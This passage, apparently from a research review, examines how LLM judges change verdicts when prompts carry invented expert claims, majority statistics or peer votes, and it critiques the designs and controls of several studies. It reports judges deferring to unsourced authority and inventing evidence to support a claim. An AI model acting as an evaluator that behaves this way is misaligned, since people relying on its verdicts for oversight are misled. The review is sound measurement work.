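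Brown and colleagues have no second set of runs without the claim, and a majority of three doesn't eliminate random changes, so some of these flips are due to chance. Results from a weaker claim give a rough upper limit on the share due to chance. Its writer "only skimmed this quickly" and thinks the agent "might not have fully completed the task". Averaged over all combinations of judge and dataset, the weaker claim reversed 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert claim. Even if chance caused every flip with the weaker claim, the expert claim would still account for 20 percentage points.

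### The expert is right only when the judge is wrong

Because the claim always contradicts the judge, the invented expert can be right only on tasks the judge got wrong. Opus 4.7 was right 76% of the time on its own, so its "expert" was right 24% of the time. A real expert would presumably be right much more often.

All four judges were more likely to follow this unreliable evaluator when their own verdict was wrong. Opus 4.7, for example, reversed 65% of its wrong verdicts and 38% of its right ones. The judges may have weighed the evaluator's claim against the evidence, or their wrong verdicts may have been less stable to begin with.

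Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 62.3%, counting flips in both directions. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy barely changed, from 74.7% to 75.1%, because it lost 78 correct verdicts and corrected 81 wrong ones. In a real pipeline, a misplaced note from an earlier evaluator would sometimes agree with the judge, so it would probably reduce Opus 4.7's accuracy less than the notes in this test did.

### Experts move the judge more than other LLM judges do

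Brown and colleagues also varied who had supposedly made the claim, testing only Sonnet 4.6. The model read records of failed tasks and marked which errors it found from a list of seven or nine kinds. The claim was that the agent had made every error on the list. The effect is the share of initially unmarked errors that the model added because of the claim.

| Supposed source | Effect |
|---|---|
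| Domain expert | 80% |
| Reviewer | 69% |
| No source given | 62% |
| Automated checker | 54% |
| Earlier LLM judge | 38% |

Sonnet 4.6 therefore gave about twice as much weight to an expert as to an earlier LLM judge. The expert was said to have "pre-tagged" the errors and the LLM judge to have "previously identified" them, but this slight difference in wording seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

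The effect also depended on what the claim asserted. It was 65% when the claim stated that the errors were present, but 22% when the claim reported that an expert had flagged them and that someone should verify this. A claim that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Sonnet 4.6 was evidently reacting to the assertion and not only to the mention of an expert.

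### Sorting the harmful flips by cause

Brown and colleagues used three LLMs to find out why judges abandoned correct verdicts. The LLMs received the correct answer and compared each judge's record with and without the claim. They then assigned each harmful flip to one of three causes by majority vote.

| Cause | What the judge does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Finds the right answer, then sides with the claim | The judge confirms that the agent copied all 200 customer records, but defers to the expert and rules that the agent failed |
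| Invented evidence | Makes up a fact or requirement that supports the claim | The judge confirms that all nine files are in the right folders, but fails the agent for supposedly working in a backup folder |
| Under-investigation | Stops before a decisive check | The agent analyses 12 made-up employees. The judge accepts this without querying the real table of about 300,000 |

Over-trust accounted for 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75% of Claude Opus's (the paper gives the Opus version as 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others). The causes were more evenly spread for the two open models. These percentages also include flips in judgments that cannot be checked automatically, such as ratings of the agent's reasoning.

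Three people independently sorted 97 of the flips on task success by cause, without seeing the models' labels. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to invented evidence. The models agreed with them on 74% of the flips but labeled 26 as invented evidence, compared with the people's 9. One of the three models, DeepSeek-R1, did no better than chance. The finding that over-trust is the most common cause is therefore fairly secure, but the models' figures for invented evidence are probably too high.

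"Over-trust" also includes cases that look more like close calls than deference. In one, a museum listed an instrument as an erhu, and the agent called it a huqin, the name of the wider family. The judge found the same facts with and without the claim, but accepted the answer only without it, and then in only two of three runs.

The two Claude judges flipped more often on tasks where they investigated for longer, though the correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23). Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that telling these judges to look harder won't help. However, the judges chose how long to investigate, and they may have taken longer on difficult tasks, where their verdicts were easier to change.

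### When the claim led to a useful check

The claim sometimes led a judge that had been wrong to the correct verdict. Brown and colleagues again used three LLMs to classify these corrections. They attributed 33% to a useful new check, 38% to a fresh reading of evidence the judge already had, and 29% to luck, where the judge just followed a claim that happened to be right.

In one web task, the agent claimed that the director Ari Aster had included *Fanny and Alexander* in a published list of favourite films. The website blocked automated visitors. Without an expert's verdict, the judge inferred from the film's fame that it was on the list. When told that an expert had found the agent's work incomplete, the judge retrieved an archived copy of the page, found that the film wasn't there, and correctly failed the agent.

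The claim contained no information about the list, so the judge corrected its verdict using evidence it found itself. Still, the claim may not have prompted the search. Without the claim, the judge had passed the agent in only two of three runs, so another run might have reached the right verdict anyway.

Earlier verdicts can also help judges correct their mistakes, so making judges ignore them can remove useful corrections. Brown and colleagues added a line telling Sonnet 4.6 that prior reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. Its harmful flip rate fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. This loss is smaller than it appears because some of the lost corrections were lucky guesses. They also tried a separate check that overturned any verdict of failure that lacked specific evidence. It preserved nearly all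 the corrections (29%) but reduced harmful flips only to 16%.

### Showing judges the votes of six peers

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, used verdicts from real LLM judges instead of those of an invented expert. Seven LLMs from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, evaluated 600 solutions to programming problems. Each model first judged alone whether a solution was correct. It then received the other six models' anonymized verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and judged again. An extensive set of software tests determined whether each solution was correct.

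Shu could compare the two rounds for 323 solutions. The judges changed 276 verdicts. The peers had split 3–3 in six of those cases. Of the other 270 changes, 260 (96.3%) went towards the peer majority.

The 96.3% mostly reflects which judges changed their verdicts, because a solution is either correct or incorrect and a judge that flips must move towards its peers if it disagreed with them and away if it agreed. The first-round votes imply that at most 408 verdicts opposed the peer majority. At least 64% of these flipped, compared with about 0.5% of the verdicts that agreed with it. This large difference could also arise if dissenting verdicts were more often careless mistakes that the judge would correct on a second reading.

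### A second look without any peers

Shu tested this possibility by asking the same judges to take a careful second look without information about their peers. Another version of the second round showed the judges real verdicts without reasons, and a third showed them random verdicts with stock reasons. The table covers the 280 solutions with readable verdicts in every version. Two of the unanimity figures are calculated from the differences Shu reports.

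| What the judges received | Unanimous panels | Share of the full increase |
|---|---|---|
| First round, each judge alone | 43.2% | – |
| Second look, no peers | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| Real verdicts, no reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

In all four versions of the second round, the judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts. The excess subtracts the flips that occur on a plain repeat. If we likewise subtracted the flips that occur on a second look without peers' votes, the real votes would appear to have almost no effect.

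The second look also changes how we should interpret the 96.3%. Judges saw no peer verdicts, yet at least 113 more panels became unanimous when only about 200 to 230 verdicts changed, so about half of those changes, and probably more, must have been towards a majority the judges couldn't see. A judge can therefore appear to follow its peers when it is only correcting the kind of mistake that puts it in the minority.

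Real votes and reasons together still raised unanimity about 10 points above the second look, and the reasons contributed 4.3 of those points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). One judge that had correctly found a bug changed its verdict because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". This looks like deference to the vote, but such cases explain only a minority of the new agreement.

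Shu's second look differs from the plain repeat used to calculate CR because it asks the judge to look again carefully, which may suggest that the first verdict was wrong or lead to a better reading of the code. The second look is the fairer control for a prompt that asks a judge to reconsider, because comparing that prompt with a plain repeat would count the effect of reconsidering as the peers' influence.

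### Real and fabricated votes

For the random verdicts, Shu made each invented peer vote "correct" with a probability of 0.82 regardless of the solution, which is about how often the real judges had voted "correct". Of 458 flips where the judge was shown a clear majority, 410 (89.5%) went towards the invented majority. Shu concludes that the judges follow whatever votes they see, even when the votes contain no information.

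The design makes this hard to establish. With six invented votes, each with an 82% chance of being "correct", about 99% of clear majorities say "correct", so a judge that switches to match the majority almost always changes its verdict from "incorrect" to "correct". Most of the solutions were correct, and judges may have changed their verdicts in the same direction if they had taken a second look without seeing any votes. Measuring the effect of the votes would require comparing the direction of the flips with and without them, and the paper's main text doesn't give that comparison.

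The unanimity figures are better evidence that the invented votes had an effect. Panels were unanimous less often with random votes (78.2%) than with no votes (83.6%), so the random votes probably changed some judges' verdicts. The effect is modest, and a test in which half of the invented majorities were for "incorrect" would measure it more cleanly.

The judges changed their verdicts at widely different rates. On the same 303 solutions, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing real votes, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. Ranking the judges by this rate gave almost the same order when the votes were invented. The ranking may show how easily each judge is swayed by others' verdicts, but it could equally reflect how often each judge changes its verdict on any second look.

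### Following the peers was usually right

On the 291 solutions that Shu could follow through three rounds of discussion, the first-round majority was right 92% of the time. When the judges disagreed, the majority was still right 91% of the time, so most of the judges that joined it were correcting an error.

The accuracy of the majority vote hardly changed, because dissenters who join a majority don't alter the result. But the errors became harder to detect. In the first round, the majority was wrong on 24 solutions, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. A developer who sends only disputed cases to a human would have caught two thirds of the errors before the discussion and none afterwards.

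These results come from the solutions that were easier to judge. Shu dropped a solution whenever any judge's reply lacked a readable verdict, which left 323 of the 600 after one round of discussion. In the first round, the judges had split 4–3 on 31% of the dropped solutions but on only 4% of those that remained. The majority was right on only 71% of the dropped solutions, so following the peers would have been riskier there.

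### Debate and judges that review other verdicts

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds CALM's majority claim to two systems in which judges exchange verdicts. The claim is still about what most people prefer, but every model receives it, so one model's response could influence the next.

In the debate system, a judge scores two responses and a critic, whose prompt encourages it to disagree, challenges the scores. The judge can then revise its scores, for up to three rounds. In the other system, a "meta-judge" receives verdicts from two to four judges and either selects the best or writes its own.

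Ma and colleagues report RR but call it the consistency rate. The table gives the results for CALM's 439 preference pairs. In the debates shown, each model argued with a copy of itself, and each meta-judge reviewed four verdicts.

| Model | Alone | Debate, one round | Debate, three rounds | Meta-judge selects | Meta-judge writes its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.740 | 0.663 | 0.704 | 0.715 | 0.752 |
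| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.768 | 0.736 | 0.708 | 0.754 | 0.722 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.688 | 0.645 | 0.642 | 0.638 | 0.692 |

Across all the pairings and a second dataset, one round of debate lowered RR by about 4 points on average, and a meta-judge lowered it by about 3. The two systems differ less than you would expect from the paper's summary, in which debate "amplifies" bias and meta-judges resist it. A meta-judge that reviewed four verdicts and wrote its own did not differ significantly from a single judge.

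Ma and colleagues also didn't run the systems twice without the majority claim. A debate involves several model replies, and a random change in any of them can alter the outcome, so verdicts might often differ between two runs even without the claim. Their other tests support this explanation. After one round of debate, consistency fell by about 8 points in the length test, 9 in the response-order test and 11 when judges first solved the problem themselves, all larger falls than in the majority-claim test. Debate may make verdicts less stable without making judges more inclined to follow a majority.

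## Whether larger, newer or reasoning judges flip less

Since panels and debates don't reliably make verdicts more stable, a developer may prefer to switch to a larger, newer or reasoning judge. Increasing size seems to help mostly among small models, and reasoning helps somewhat. It is harder to tell whether newer judges do better, because testers have rarely given old and new models the same test.

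### Size within one model family

Koo and colleagues ran CoBBLEr on three sizes of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna. The first two columns of scores give the share of pairs in which the judge followed the inserted sentence both times (a random judge would score 0.25). The third comes from the order test, which has no majority claim.

| Judge | 85% claim | Irrelevant sentence | First response chosen in both orders | Readable replies, all tests |
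|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 98% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 54% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 86% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 87% |
| Vicuna 33B | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 99% |

Llama 2's bandwagon score falls steadily as model size increases, but among the Vicuna models the smallest has the lowest score. Koo and colleagues nevertheless describe Vicuna as more resilient at larger sizes, which fits the results of the test that adds an irrelevant sentence better than those of the test that adds a majority claim.

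Vicuna 33B is the only Vicuna model that clearly reacted to the content of the majority claim. The two smaller models followed an irrelevant sentence about apples and oranges roughly as often as the majority claim, while the 33B model followed the claim far more often than the irrelevant sentence. The larger model was apparently better than the smaller ones at ignoring the irrelevant sentence, but not at ignoring the majority claim.

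Position preferences make these scores harder to compare. If the order of the responses stays fixed, a judge that always picks the first one scores 0, even if a claim would sway it without that habit. Vicuna 33B picked the first response in both orders for 95% of pairs, so a claim favoring the second response usually had to overcome a strong preference. The claims may therefore have influenced it more than the 13B model, even though it scored 0.69 and the 13B model scored 0.81. Llama 2 7B's moderate score of 0.42 may also understate the effect, because the model almost always chose the first response when the prompt contained no claim.

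### Unreadable replies can look like robustness

Llama 2 70B had an apparently excellent score of 0.04, but only 43% of its replies in the bandwagon test contained a readable verdict. Koo and colleagues report that models with this problem often repeated the prompt or continued one of the responses instead of judging. They used a Microsoft library to control the output of Vicuna and the OpenAI models, but not of Llama 2, so the setup may have caused some of its failures.

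A tester can handle an unreadable reply in several ways, and each can flatter the judge:

- **Count it as unbiased.** A judge that never gives a verdict then scores a perfect 0.
- **Replace it with a default verdict.** If every failure becomes a vote for A, a judge that always fails has an RR of 1. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used such a default in the first round of a debate experiment, and warn that they can't separate its effect from the debate's.
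- **Leave it out.** The score then covers only the pairs on which the judge managed to answer, and these may not be typical.

CoBBLEr evidently leaves unreadable replies out of its bandwagon scores. OLMo scored 0.83 although only 42% of its replies were readable, and its score could not have exceeded 0.42 if the unreadable ones had counted as unbiased.

If failures occurred at random, both of Llama 2 70B's replies were readable for only about 18% of the pairs, or roughly 1,100 of 6,000. Its score over all pairs could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.82, depending on what it would have done on the rest. The drop from 0.42 at 7B to 0.28 at 13B is better supported, although readability fell there too.

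LLaMA 65B is the extreme case, with a score of 0.0 and only 3% readable replies, or about 315 out of 10,500. If failures were random, only about five pairs would have had two readable verdicts. A judge that tossed a coin would score 0 on five pairs about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 also scored 0.0, but its score is far more reliable because 99% of its replies were readable.

A fairer comparison uses only the items on which both judges gave a readable verdict, as Yang, Hou and Yang do, and reports how many items it excludes.

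### Better evidence on size

The bias-detector tests of Yang, Bao and colleagues give clearer evidence about model size, because three sizes of LLaMA-3.1 judged the same pairs. The misleading claim lowered accuracy by about 28 points for the 8B model but by no more than 2 for the 70B and 405B models, so most of the benefit of larger size came between 8B and 70B.

Yang, Hou and Yang found a similar pattern in general accuracy when they tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46% at 1.7B to 62% at 4B, but only to 68% at 32B. After correction for multiple tests, only the step from 1.7B to 4B was significant, and only on two of the four datasets.

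They swapped the order of the responses but didn't test majority claims. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their choice less often (a correlation of −0.96). Qwen3-1.7B changed its choice in 32% of pairs, and MiniMax's models in 12 to 15%. If majority claims affect judges the way order does, a stronger judge should flip less often but still flip sometimes. That assumption is doubtful, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest order effect in CALM and the largest bandwagon effect.

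### Reasoning models and their closest relatives

A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers. These steps could help a judge evaluate the responses independently, or they could give it more opportunity to rationalize the majority view.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (April 2025) compares two reasoning models with three ordinary LLMs. DeepSeek-R1 shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. GPT-4o has no reasoning counterpart in the study. The response pairs come from four of CALM's five preference datasets, and the claim always backs the worse response. Each cell gives accuracy without and with the claim, averaged over three runs.

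| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Python | Truthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% → 19% | 67% → 35% | 85% → 55% | 68% → 40% |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 73% → 29% | 70% → 35% | 65% → 53% | 62% → 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% → 25% | 78% → 42% | 75% → 45% | 62% → 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73% → 37% | 71% → 54% | 74% → 58% | 63% → 50% |
| GPT-4o | 76% → 65% | 72% → 65% | 79% → 72% | 65% → 61% |

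The matched pairs suggest that reasoning models are more robust to the claim, although the paper concludes that they show "no improvement in robustness". Averaged over the four datasets, DeepSeek-V3 lost 33 points when the claim was added and DeepSeek-R1 lost 21, while Llama 3.3 lost 37 and R1-70b lost 28. The reasoning model lost less in seven of the eight comparisons. Reasoning alone is not a safeguard, however, since R1 still lost 36 points on Emerton. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost only 7 points on average.

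The Llama comparison is the weaker of the two because some of its figures are inconsistent. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of verdicts that changed. On Truthy, Llama 3.3 lost 28 points, but its RR of 0.81 means only 19% of its verdicts changed. On Python, it lost 30 points, but only 23% of its verdicts changed. This is possibly because unreadable replies counted as wrong in the accuracy but were left out of the RR. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are consistent in this respect, apart from rounding.

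The study also summarises examples of reasoning in which the model starts with its own assessment, notes that it conflicts with the majority, and gradually changes its criteria until they favour the popular response. The summary doesn't give a count of how often this happened, and a written chain of reasoning may not reveal what caused the verdict.

The ranking changed when a few lines in the system prompt told the judges not to let popular opinion sway them. On Truthy with the claim, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 43% to 72%, overtaking R1's, which rose from 50% to 68%. Llama 3.3 also overtook R1-70b, 66% to 54%. DeepSeek-V3 was now 10 points more accurate than with no claim at all, so it may have started choosing against the majority. Even so, the reasoning models' advantage in this test was smaller than the effect of the added instructions.

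### Factual questions and matters of preference

The same study also used questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. The claim was that most people chose a particular wrong answer. Average accuracy across the five models fell by 0 to 4 points, depending on the subject, compared with 17 to 38 points on the preference datasets.

| Judge | Maths accuracy | Maths RR | Chemistry accuracy | Chemistry RR |
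|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% → 37% | 0.64 | 35% → 43% | 0.55 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 37% → 37% | 0.48 | 34% → 36% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% → 54% | 0.76 | 53% → 47% | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 92% → 82% | 0.82 | 76% → 81% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 55% → 56% | 0.63 | 53% → 43% | 0.37 |

The table omits history and psychology because each R1 model has identical published figures for the two subjects, which suggests a copying error. The history figures are probably the wrong ones, since DeepSeek-R1's 82% accuracy without a claim matches its psychology accuracy in the paper's other tests but not its history accuracy.

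The large difference between facts and preferences seems real. A model can solve a maths problem without considering what others answered, but a preference label records what someone liked, so a claim about popularity seems more relevant. However, the two tasks also differ in format. The preference task compares two responses, while the exam questions offer ten answers, so a model that abandons the right one has nine wrong ones to choose from.

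The results in these two subjects give little support to the paper's other conclusion, that reasoning models resist the majority claim better on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 was by far the most accurate judge with the claim present, but it was also the most accurate without it. Its accuracy in maths fell by 10 points, more than any other model's. R1-70b kept its accuracy, but so did Llama 3.3 on average.

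RR is also misleading here because guessing alone can lower it. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among the ten options on the rest. If it were asked the same questions again without the claim, it would repeat the answers it knows and about a tenth of its guesses, so its RR would roughly equal its accuracy. A model with 55% accuracy would have an RR of about 0.55 even if it ignored the claim. Only two RRs are clearly below this benchmark, GPT-4o's in chemistry (0.37 against an accuracy of 53%) and DeepSeek-R1's in maths (0.82 against 92%). The study didn't repeat the questions without the claim, so we can't check whether the claim caused either gap.

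Small differences mean little, because R1-70b's maths accuracy without inserted text is 37% in the bandwagon test but 57% in the false-authority test.

### One model with thinking on and off

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, so a tester can turn reasoning on without changing the model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (September 2025) does this with Qwen3-4B on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. It inserts a claim that 90% of people believe one of the assistants is better. A control adds a few sentences about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter.

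The paper reports "consistency" but doesn't define it separately for this test. Since the method follows CALM, the term presumably means RR, and the table converts it to flip rates.

| Category | Claim, no thinking | Shelter note, no thinking | Claim, thinking | Shelter note, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 7.8% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Chat Hard | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 10.9% |
| Safety | 9.7% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
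| Reasoning | 15.6% | 15.6% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Average | 13.5% | 10.8% | 8.2% | 6.2% |

Thinking lowered the average flip rate by about 5 points when the claim was present. It helped most in the Reasoning category, which contains maths and programming, and least in ordinary chat.

But thinking lowered the flip rate almost as much with the shelter note as with the majority claim. The claim caused 2.6 points more flips than the note when the judges didn't think first, and 2.0 points more when they did. In Chat Hard, where the responses differ subtly, the gap was nearly 5 points in both modes. So most of the drop in flips came from steadier verdicts in general, not from resistance to the majority.

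Thinking may reduce flips by making close comparisons clearer. With no bandwagon claim in the prompt, thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the full Reasoning category from 77% to 96%. A judge that has found the bug in one of two programs has less reason to change its verdict, whatever claim follows.

The test reports neither accuracy with the claim added nor a repeat run without it, so it can't show whether the extra flips went towards the majority. The sampling temperature also differed slightly between the modes, at 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it. Fewer than 1% of Qwen3-4B's verdicts had the wrong format in either mode, so unreadable replies aren't a concern.

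Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with both studies. The two judges with the lowest bias sensitivity in JudgeBiasBench's bandwagon test, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, though the test doesn't compare them with non-reasoning versions.

### Newer judges

The best comparison between generations is Lukassen and colleagues' rerun of CALM, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had an excess of 15 points and the 2026 LLM judges had 1 to 6. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o had an excess of only 3, so most of the improvement had happened by then.

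Consecutive releases may not differ. Yang, Hou and Yang tested MiniMax's M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7 and found no significant change in accuracy from one to the next on any of their datasets. M2.7 still changed its choice in 14.7% of pairs when the responses swapped places.

Comparing results from different papers is much riskier. GPT-4o had an RR of 0.79 in CALM, 0.90 on average in the DeepSeek comparison and 0.92 in the rerun, although most of the pairs came from the same public datasets. Since one judge's RR can differ by 13 points between tests, a similar gap between an old judge in one paper and a new judge in another does not show that either judge flips less.

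### GPT-4's perfect score and GPT-4-Turbo's flips

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored a perfect 0.0 on CoBBLEr, but its successor, GPT-4-Turbo, changed 36% of its verdicts in CALM. This is the most striking apparent step backwards, though several differences between the tests could explain it.

The scoring rules differ, because CALM also counts flips away from the majority. GPT-4's 0.0 means it rarely, if ever, flipped towards the majority, but it could still have flipped away from it. GPT-4 also scored 0.0 with the 0% claim and with the irrelevant sentence. Those scores don't rule out flips away from the majority either, but the simpler explanation is that GPT-4 ignored all three sentences.

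Chance accounts for about 14.4 of the 36 points, judging by GPT-4-Turbo's plain repeat, though that rate may come from different pairs. In another CALM test, Ye and colleagues also used 150 preference pairs, this time adding notes about an assistant's identity, and GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.5% of its verdicts. If these were the same 150 pairs as in the bandwagon test, chance can't have changed much more than 14.5% of the verdicts there.

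GPT-4 was also very steady in CoBBLEr, scoring 0.0 at a higher temperature than in CALM. A judge that changed 14.4% of its verdicts at random would score about 0.07, because it would follow both claims by chance in half of the pairs where its verdict changed.

CoBBLEr's clearer pairs could explain the difference from CALM. CoBBLEr compares responses from models of very different ability and supplies a reference answer, while CALM's preference pairs are often close. But GPT-4 can't have found every CoBBLEr pair clear, because swapping the responses changed its choice in 23% of them. The majority claim still had no visible effect, even though those pairs were close enough for order to change the choice.

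CALM's released data always puts the better response first, but this matters less. If the claim always backed the second response, more of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts could flip, perhaps 72% instead of half. That could enlarge an existing effect by up to 44%, but it couldn't create one.

CoBBLEr and CALM both tested ChatGPT, though perhaps different versions of it. ChatGPT scored 0.86 on CoBBLEr, far worse than GPT-4, but flipped 31% of its verdicts in CALM, slightly fewer than GPT-4-Turbo. If CALM were just a harsher test, ChatGPT should still have done much worse than GPT-4-Turbo. Either GPT-4-Turbo was easier to sway than GPT-4, or something in CoBBLEr helped GPT-4 much more than ChatGPT. The reference answer is a good candidate, since it helps only a judge that can use it. To decide, a tester would have to run both GPT-4 models on the same prompts, with and without a reference answer.

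### Which comparisons are sound

Comparing judges requires testing them on the same items and scoring them the same way. Even then, a difference between them does not show that size, age or reasoning caused it.

| Comparison | Same items | Same scoring | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, 70B and 405B (Yang, Bao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Sound, but no plain repeat |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B (Koo and colleagues) | Nearly, some replies unreadable | Yes | Usable with caution, since position preferences differ |
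| Llama 2 70B and the smaller versions (Koo and colleagues) | No, most replies unreadable | Yes | Unsound |
| Vicuna 7B, 13B and 33B (Koo and colleagues) | Nearly, some replies unreadable | Yes | Usable with caution, since position preferences differ |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on preference pairs (*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*) | Yes | Yes | Sound, but no plain repeat |
| Llama 3.3 and R1-70b on preference pairs (same study) | Yes | Unclear, some figures conflict | Doubtful |
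| RR on factual questions and on preference pairs (same study) | No | No, ten options against two | Unsound; compare the accuracy losses |
| Qwen3-4B with and without thinking (*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*) | Yes | Yes | Sound for stability, not for the direction of flips |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and the 2026 LLM judges (Lukassen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, with a plain repeat | Sound |
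| GPT-4 in CoBBLEr and GPT-4-Turbo in CALM | No | No | Unsound |

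## What an inserted claim can and cannot show

A sound comparison can show that one judge changes more verdicts than another when the prompt includes a majority claim. It can't show that the changes are mistakes. For that, the benchmarks rely on a short argument:

1. The inserted claim carries no information about which response is better.
2. Only the claim differs between the two prompts.
3. A changed verdict is therefore due to something other than quality, so the judge is biased.

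Lukassen and colleagues compare most of CALM's tests to invariance tests, in which a tester alters something that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. The argument fails if the alteration does matter, as it does in one CALM test that keeps the final answer of the better response but replaces the reasoning with nonsense. In one example, the rewritten solution works out the price of a pen using a riddle of the Sphinx and a dragon's scale. A judge is right to change its verdict after this kind of rewrite.

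A claim that most people prefer one response falls somewhere between the dragon's scale, which should change the judge's verdict, and a remark about an assistant's love of pasta, which shouldn't.

### An honest majority is evidence

Suppose a judge gives response A a 60% chance of being better than response B. It then learns that most people prefer B, and that such majorities are right three times in four. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, it should switch to B.

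The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that A is better divided by the probability that B is. The judge's initial odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A majority for B is three times as likely when B is better (75%) as when A is better (25%), so learning of that majority divides the odds by 3.

| | Judge 60% sure of A | Judge 90% sure of A |
|---|---|---|
| Odds for A before the claim | 1.5 | 9 |
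| After an honest majority for B | 0.5 | 3 |
| After a claim for B, if half of such claims are made up | 0.9 | 5.4 |

Odds of 0.5 mean A has a one-in-three chance of being better. The judge that was 90% sure ends at odds of 3, or 75%, and should keep its verdict.

The last row assumes that the made-up claims name A and B equally often, regardless of quality. Such a mixture is right 62.5% of the time, so it divides the odds by 62.5 / 37.5, or about 1.67. The less certain judge should still switch, but only just, and it should stay with A if more than 60% of the claims are made up. In general, a judge should switch when the percentage of such claims that are right is higher than its percentage confidence in its own choice.

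The same flip can therefore be a mistake or good reasoning, depending on the setting. The case for switching is strongest when the judge's task is to predict what people like. Ye and colleagues took their bandwagon pairs from the part of CALM that covers alignment with human feedback. If the goal is to find the response people prefer, a true report of what 90% of them prefer nearly provides the answer. Lukassen and colleagues give the example of a judge that stands in for human perception by rating whether an explanation would help a lay reader. A real poll of lay readers would be very useful to that judge.

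### Why the benchmarks still count a flip as bias

The best reply is that the tester asked for an independent verdict. CALM's instructions tell the judge to evaluate the quality of the responses and to "be as objective as possible". Independence is also useful in practice, because a developer who already has a poll favouring B may want a second opinion. If the judge favours A on its own reading of the responses but switches to B after seeing the poll, the developer sees two sources in agreement when the same people's opinions have been counted twice.

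On this view, a judge that follows an honest majority may be more accurate and still fail at its task. Whether following the majority counts as bias depends on what the developer wanted the judge to do.

The second part of the reply, that the statistic is false, is weaker than it sounds because the judge can't tell this from the sentence alone. Koo and colleagues backed each response in turn, so their claims were right exactly half the time and carried no information. Lukassen and colleagues always backed the response labelled as worse, so their claims were always wrong according to the labels. A judge can't detect either pattern because it sees only one prompt at a time.

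The missing source is a better reason for doubt. The judge can't tell from the sentence who the people were, how many there were or how they compared the responses. Often nobody could have asked them, because developers usually send a judge responses that a model has just produced. A judge that took this into account might well conclude that most such claims are made up, and it would then be right to stay with A in the example above.

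Koo and colleagues partly concede the objection. One of their criteria for a good bias test is that the prompt contains no leading statements. A majority claim is leading by design, and they acknowledge that tests with inserted text don't entirely meet the criterion.

The probabilities from the typed decision models (TDMs) offer a rough check on whether a judge gave the claim too much weight. A majority that is right three times in four can raise the probability of the response it backs by at most 0.27, and only in a fairly close comparison. Clef's average increase was 0.26 over all pairs, including the clear ones, so it must have given more weight to an unsourced majority than the judge in the example gives to an honest one. Jev's average increase of 0.17 would require a majority that is right at least two times in three, and Tev1's 0.04 one that is right at least 54% of the time. These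 minimums assume that each model gave every claim the same weight. Clef's probabilities are also poorly calibrated, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, Clef's reaction is hard to defend as a sensible use of weak evidence.

### What else the added sentence changes

The other premise, that only the claim differs, is true of the text. But adding the claim also makes the prompt longer, names one of the responses and puts that name near the end. The verdict can also change by chance when the judge is asked again. Each control addresses only some of these problems.

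| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the original prompt | That chance alone explains the flips | Whether any added sentence would have had the same effect |
| Adding a neutral note about one response | That naming a response is enough | Whether the words "is better" have an effect of their own |
| Backing each response in turn | That the added sentence makes the judge favour A or B whatever it claims | Why the judge moves towards the backed response |

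A plain repeat also can't stand in for the second-look control when the prompt asks the judge to reconsider.

All eight TDMs gave a response a slightly lower average probability, by 0.01 to 0.04, after a neutral note that its author was a software engineer, and a higher one, by 0.04 to 0.26, after a claim that most people preferred it. Mentioning a response therefore didn't by itself make the TDMs favor it.

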